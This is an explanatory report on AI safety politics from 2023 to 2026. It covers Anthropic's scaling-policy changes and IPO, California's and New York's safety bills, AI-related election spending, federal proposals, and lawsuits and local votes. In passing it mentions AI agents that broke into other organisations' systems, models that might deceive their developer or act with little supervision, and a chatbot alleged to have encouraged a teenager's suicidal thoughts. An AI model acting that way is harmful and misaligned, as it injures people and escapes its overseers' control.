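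The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one lab could well leave the world no safer. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop regardless of them was valuable because keeping it would require a sacrifice. The promise could show other labs that a pause was possible and give governments an example to cite. Any lab, even a careless one, can justify carrying on by saying that the others would continue without it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, has not yet arisen, and it dropped the promise before having to give up a launch to keep it.

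Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He thinks specific promises were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals on which the company grades itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he objects that people had relied on those promises to make important decisions, and that labs and governments will now find it harder to trust one another. In a second post on the new policy, he calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

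By Gamson's tests, the outcome is mixed. People who wanted protection against biological weapons got substantive measures from Anthropic, which counts as a full response, though the measures were easy for the company to bear. Others wanted a lab to stop when it could not make its models safe. They got a written promise that was later replaced with a weaker one, which counts as co-optation.

### A threshold and a share sale

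Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. The policy defines this threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic "observes or expects", if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

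Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power that would once have been needed to match them, at double the pace they would improve 81-fold (nine times nine). Anthropic clarified this demanding definition in July 2026, saying that a steady overall pace would not count as doubling, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

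The announcement came in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself seem to have crossed the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

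METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold earlier, by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of double, from figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

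Under the original design, a model that crossed a threshold too early would have stopped the company's work. Meeting this threshold instead commits Anthropic to security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports that outsiders review. The word "expects" lets the company start these useful steps before the evidence is complete, but they don't by themselves slow AI development.

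The same amendment set the price range for the shares, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion on November 19, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* estimates that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

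Anthropic tried to keep its new shareholders from controlling it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. On most other matters, a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, but neither can vote its shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

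There are two reasons to doubt that this would hold in a crisis. First, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, so the trust could not easily stop a launch that both wanted. The second reason is money. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and its power came from running the computers. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google in the same way, and it has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. The share sale could pay roughly the first year of those bills, but a longer pause would leave the company owing money for machines it was not using.

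### Can people who depend on the industry restrain it?

The share sale also enriched much of the movement that is supposed to watch the company. The co-founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, or close to $120 billion. Effective altruism will probably have a large influence on where such money goes, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Even when Anthropic was worth a quarter as much, the founders' pledges came to nearly ten times all that Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

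This worries people who want the industry stopped. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the companies and too willing to let machines take over from people. He wants humanists to lead instead. The money can influence charities even if nobody threatens them. A law against building superintelligence would cut the value of Anthropic's shares, so a charity that hopes to be given some has a reason to campaign for something milder.

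Dependence was a problem before the sale. In its report on the field's insularity, Transformer found that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many safety researchers in the Bay Area have close friends, former colleagues or partners at the labs. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but members of a small group who live, work and date together can assume they are right because they all agree.

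The evidence about researchers inside the companies is more direct. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right, and researchers learned to avoid projects they might never be allowed to publish. Another said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but they describe how commercial pressure can shape research without anyone falsifying a result.

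Independent checks could correct for this, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person coded the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

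One argument for staying close to the companies is access, since outsiders cannot study a model that has not been released. Research published slowly may also be out of date when it appears. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Personal trust lets researchers share findings in a message instead of waiting for a journal. The movement can also claim credit for drawing attention to AI safety. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the geneticist Nadav Brandes says that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

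People with financial ties to an AI company sometimes still speak out against its work. Tallinn signed the 2023 pause letter two years after he invested in Anthropic, publicly asking a company he partly owned to stop its most important work, but Anthropic continued.

METR is a better test of what closeness to the industry can achieve. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, the kind of background that critics distrust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and learned about models the public had never seen. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. It also publicly said that Anthropic's own risk report had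 understated the acceleration, a criticism it could make only because it had figures that outsiders lacked.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it would be a good safety reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

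Anthropic recognises part of the problem in its own policy. It bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and the reviewers must not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. It also excludes teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The rules do not mention non-profits whose donors own Anthropic shares.

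## Safety bills in California, New York and Congress

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy in 2026 because nobody outside the company had the power to hold it to the old one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had tried to change that in February 2024 by introducing Senate Bill 1047, which would have turned many of the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. Wiener represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters.

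### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. Few if any models of the time were that large. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, the part of the bill closest to the fear of machines escaping control.

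Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would also have had to undergo a yearly independent audit and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

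A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety risked a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to stop.

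### Who wanted the bill and who did not

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, which in California means that they proposed the bill and helped to write it. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode, a group founded by students. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety flaws, and compulsory audits might have brought it customers. When critics pointed this out, he said he would give up his stake. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all supported the bill.

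OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener, saying that it supported federal regulation. The company argued that the bill could slow innovation in California and drive talent away, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that moving away would not help a company because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. In a letter described in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024), former OpenAI researchers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that Sam Altman kept calling for regulation while his company was opposing the bill. The licences Altman had proposed in 2023 were stricter than anything in SB 1047.

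Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta, which gave away its models' weights, objected that a developer cannot control how others use a model once it is public. This was the most serious objection. Wiener addressed part of it by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model responsible for the result. Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, which are easy to make and hard to foresee.

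The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. Hardly any start-up could afford a $100 million training run, so few would have had duties under the bill. It could have affected them mainly indirectly, because many build products on models that Meta and others give away.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted most of these changes in August. Dario Amodei then wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk backed the bill even though it would have covered his company, xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs asked Newsom to sign it,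 some of them against their employers' position.

The first version of Wiener's bill let a developer escape most duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant it reasonably believed that the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one (Foley & Lardner, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The final text required reasonable care instead. That change was sensible, because no test can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The final text also tied the largest penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat, which is harder to defend if the harm might be irreversible.

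The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### What survived in SB 53

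Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group reported growing evidence of severe risks and recommended that companies be more open about them. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of the new law, and the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) supports that description.

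| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Write, publish and follow one | The same | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus some contractors and advisers | Staff responsible for the risk of serious incidents | Kept, but narrower |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, but slower |
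| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Public report with each new model | No | Yes | Added |
| Regular summaries for the state of risks from models used only inside the company | No | Yes | Added |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 to 30 percent of the model's computing cost | $1 million per violation | Cut |

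Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 does not explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it concentrates on the largest companies even more. The bills differed in how much those companies would have to do.

Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project. In a letter reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), they assured legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Legislators had modeled the requirements on the labs' own safety frameworks. Companies must now follow their frameworks by law, which is a real gain, but they can still rewrite them if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The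 largest penalty amounts to at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 would probably not have counted, unless they had also deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe clearly more likely. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

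Staff got part of what the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked for. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, and none may punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or a federal authority. This protection does not cover employees who go to the press.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The opponents listed by the Rules Committee are business associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. A company can leave the objections to its trade association and so stay off such a list.

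### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path in six months. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped it with SB 53 as part of a shift from liability towards transparency. But the version that passed still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

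Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law still requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Hochul signed it days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

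### Subpoenas and a charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his house that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages about the company with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was then considering SB 53. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its defence against Musk's lawsuit, in which Encode had filed a brief opposing the company's restructuring. NBC News found that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

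Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved. That was a fair question in a lawsuit brought by a competitor. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also supported SB 53. He said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

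Demands that broad are hard to explain by an interest in Musk's money, because OpenAI could have learned little about that money from messages with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his career by doing so. The subpoenas didn't stop the bill, but answering one can take a small organisation weeks and cost it a lawyer's fees.

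That same month, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that, to protect start-ups, Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

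On SB 53, Amodei has the stronger argument. A start-up that trains a very large model has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, while Anthropic has to do that and much more. The smaller companies got the better terms, as small oil refiners did in George Stigler's figures. The charge is stronger against rules that Anthropic might want later, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars could more easily afford costly mandatory testing. The companies and investors who campaigned for one light national law in place of the states' stronger ones were also asking for regulation that suited them.

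### Money for both sides

That campaign moved into elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025, and Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI believes only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports state laws. Both companies say they are independent of the committees.

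| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override without a strong federal standard |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated non-profit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
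| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two races were still undecided. Anthropic (2026) says its $40 million paid for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its policy work can spend more of its other donations on candidates. The public cannot check how much this happened because many of Public First's donors are anonymous.

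Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election filings that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, the most they spent on any close race. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

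The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Bores, the RAISE Act's author, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, his race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, which probably made the defeat less useful as a warning to other politicians. The attack also helped the other side raise money. A week after the primary, Public First's non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). OpenAI employees protested so strongly that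 Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Wiener won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may disappoint it. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

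The two networks can look much alike to people outside the industry. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines the two camps' donations, more than $180 million in total, and treats the whole sum as a small group's attempt to buy influence over its own regulation. The camps want different laws, but neither represents voters who think AI companies should not finance elections at all.

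### Three bills in Washington

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Another attempt to override them came on June 4, 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. A federal law would have overridden the safety laws of California, New York and, by then, Illinois. In return, independent organisations would have reviewed frontier developers' safety work. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought the override made it worse than nothing.

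In some respects the draft was stricter than the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a safety incident did not require anyone to be hurt. The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July with other members of both parties. That version would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

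By December Trahan had a revised version of the bill without Obernolte's name on it, and two more proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Neither chamber of Congress has passed any of them.

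- **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan): relies on independent organisations to check companies and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat): also relies on independent checks, but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy): places government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and makes developers liable when a model does unintended harm to third parties.

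The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, which Anthropic's threshold was supposed to guard against. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the rules could take effect several model generations late.

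All three proposals would give the government the power to stop a release, which California and New York had removed from their bills. Because the proposals are federal, they also avoid an objection OpenAI made to SB 1047 in 2024, that safety rules should come from the federal government.

### Did the split help the bills?

The prediction that the industry would divide fits its response better than the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of catastrophe and publish safety frameworks, yet they took different sides on SB 1047, and people connected with them paid for opposing campaigns in 2026. OpenAI employees also objected to the subpoenas and to donations by the company's president.

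The split made it easier to pass a law. When opponents said that regulation would cripple the industry, Wiener could point to a leading lab, and to a hundred employees of that lab and its competitors, who disagreed. The 2024 bill still failed. The 2025 bill had firmer support from Anthropic, but it was also much weaker and followed the advice of the governor's own experts, and any of these could explain why it became law.

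It also made the laws weaker. Anthropic was the only leading lab willing to consider supporting SB 1047, and it used that position to get the agency removed from the bill and the penalties limited. Afterwards, in SB 53, the advocates kept the parts that companies could most easily accept. They had wanted California to have the power to stop a dangerous release but got only disclosure, which is nearer to co-optation than to a full response. This influence therefore explains the content of SB 53, even though the companies disagreed about whether to support it.

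Anthropic has since moved towards the original demand. In July 2026 it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This could mean that Anthropic has genuinely, if belatedly, accepted the safety argument. But the position also costs less for a company that can easily afford the tests, and it is hard to reconcile with the much weaker federal bill that Anthropic reportedly circulated in private.

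Events probably influenced the federal bills more than either company did. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could hack, and the hacking incidents and the dispute over data centres followed. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped the Democrats to win Congress. This fits Jack Goldstone's finding that protest groups succeed in national crises, regardless of how well they are organised.

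The industry is divided, but it is still a strong obstacle to safety bills in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. Public First and its allies have to win over senators from both parties, and Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. Leading the Future needs 41 senators to block a bill, and it had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign.

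## Opposition from outside the industry: writers, authors, families and data centre neighbours

The safety bills had supporters and opponents inside the AI companies. Over the same years, people with no tie to those companies pursued their own complaints through strikes, lawsuits and ballots. They wanted to keep writing scripts, get paid for their books, protect their children or stop a data centre going up next door, and few of them worried about machines escaping control. Unlike the insiders, they had hardly any access to the companies, but they could sometimes force them to act.

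### The screenwriters' contract

In the spring of 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, asked the studios to promise not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, treat its output as source material (which can reduce a writer's fee and credit), or train it on writers' work. The studios refused and instead offered yearly meetings to discuss new technology, which in Gamson's terms was an offer of co-optation.

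The writers went on strike in May and stayed out for 148 days. Carpenter reports in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract* that they were largely celebrating their new contract when the strike ended. It met most of their first two demands. A writer who starts from an AI draft gets the pay and credit due for original work, and a studio cannot require anyone to use AI and must disclose which material came from it. The third demand remained unresolved because the union only reserved its right to object to training.

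The next contract, which runs until May 2030, came without a strike. Members ratified it in April 2026 with 90.38 percent in favour, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026), though Screen Daily notes that only 4,738 people voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The contract keeps all the AI protections of 2023, according to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. On training, it adds little beyond requiring studios to notify the union if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and allowing the union to ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers.

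The studios cannot drop any of these terms before 2030 unless the union agrees. But they are mostly customers of the AI industry, so the contract shows what organised workers can get from an employer who wants to use AI. It places no duties on OpenAI or Anthropic, which build it.

### The authors' $1.5 billion

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, a frontier lab, in 2024 for copying their books without permission to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but may not use pirated ones.

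The authors had therefore lost on training, but the piracy claim gave them strong bargaining power, because American law sets copyright damages per work. The settlement covered 482,460 works. At $750 each, the most common award, Anthropic would have owed about $362 million. At $150,000 each, the maximum for deliberate infringement, it would have owed about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs.

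A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. By then authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that authors generally have to split the money equally with a publisher that still holds the rights, and that many pirated books didn't qualify because nobody had registered their copyright in time. At the end of August an author who objected to these terms appealed, which could delay the payments.

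The settlement closed the case without setting a precedent for other AI companies, and Alsup's view of legally bought books does not bind other judges. Authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits.

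If the appeals fail, Anthropic cannot get the money back. The authors got compensation for piracy but no say in how AI companies use their work, and Anthropic can keep training on books it buys. The payment equals less than 2 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale four months later.

### The families' lawsuits

Families who sued over harm to their children wanted the products to change. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. He had been having intimate conversations with one of the chatbots for months. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

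Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The ruling gave the families leverage, because a company that loses a product liability case may have to pay damages and disclose in court what it knew about the defect. Other families sued too. In the autumn of 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, before any jury had decided whether the companies were liable.

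Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and asked for damages, age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests of the model, GPT-4o, to launch before Google. Jan Leike had made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in the week GPT-4o launched.

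OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls that September, including alerts when a child seems to be in acute distress, and began estimating users' ages a few months later. These changes quickly gave the Raines part of what they wanted, but in November 2025 OpenAI denied in court that it had caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product. It faced seven more lawsuits that month.

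Neither company promised to keep these changes permanently, and either could easily reverse them. But a California law that Garcia campaigned for, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue.

### What a local vote can stop

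People who live near AI data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and secretive planning. Local measures on data centres went to a vote on November 3, 2026. CNBC and the elections site Ballotpedia counted 41 of them in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio, and voters went against the industry in all but one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Americans Voted Down Data Centers in Every Single Ballot Measure Except One*. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centre projects, more cautiously counted at least 36 victories for limits, based on unofficial returns, in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

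The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the mayor and chamber of commerce campaigned against the restrictions, and that a councilman feared the developer would take its site and the tax revenue out of the town.

Some of the measures were much stronger than others. In Morgan, Illinois, 88 percent of voters only advised county officials to impose restrictions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned large data centres and removed the mayor and two other commissioners after the city approved one for Meta.

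A ban is most effective before a developer has its permits. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June by a vote of 86 percent to 14, and the ban applied to at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Trenton, Ohio, may have acted too late. Four-fifths of its voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, but the developer Prologis says its earlier approvals still hold. Prologis has sued the city and is still building, according to Knobel's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026).

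Lawsuits can also make resistance expensive. In Urbana, Ohio, the developer Thor Equities sued in June over earlier restrictions and has offered the city $50 million to settle. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city could be liable for more than $100 million if it continues to fight the suit. Voters banned such projects anyway, and it is unclear how the ban affects the case.

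So far local opposition has barely slowed the national expansion. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which checked local moratoriums against the records of individual projects. A moratorium usually freezes new applications. It delays a data centre only if it covers the site, is in force when the developer needs a permit, and leaves no way around it. Michigan had 45 moratoriums but almost no affected projects. SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay 2.3 gigawatts of capacity nationwide, compared with the 38 gigawatts it forecast would open in 2027.

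Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, reports a much larger figure. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The two findings are compatible because residents can defeat a project by many means besides a moratorium, and a developer who loses one site can look for another. Moving a data centre to the next county is a complete win for the residents who opposed it, but it does nothing for people who fear the AI that will be trained there.

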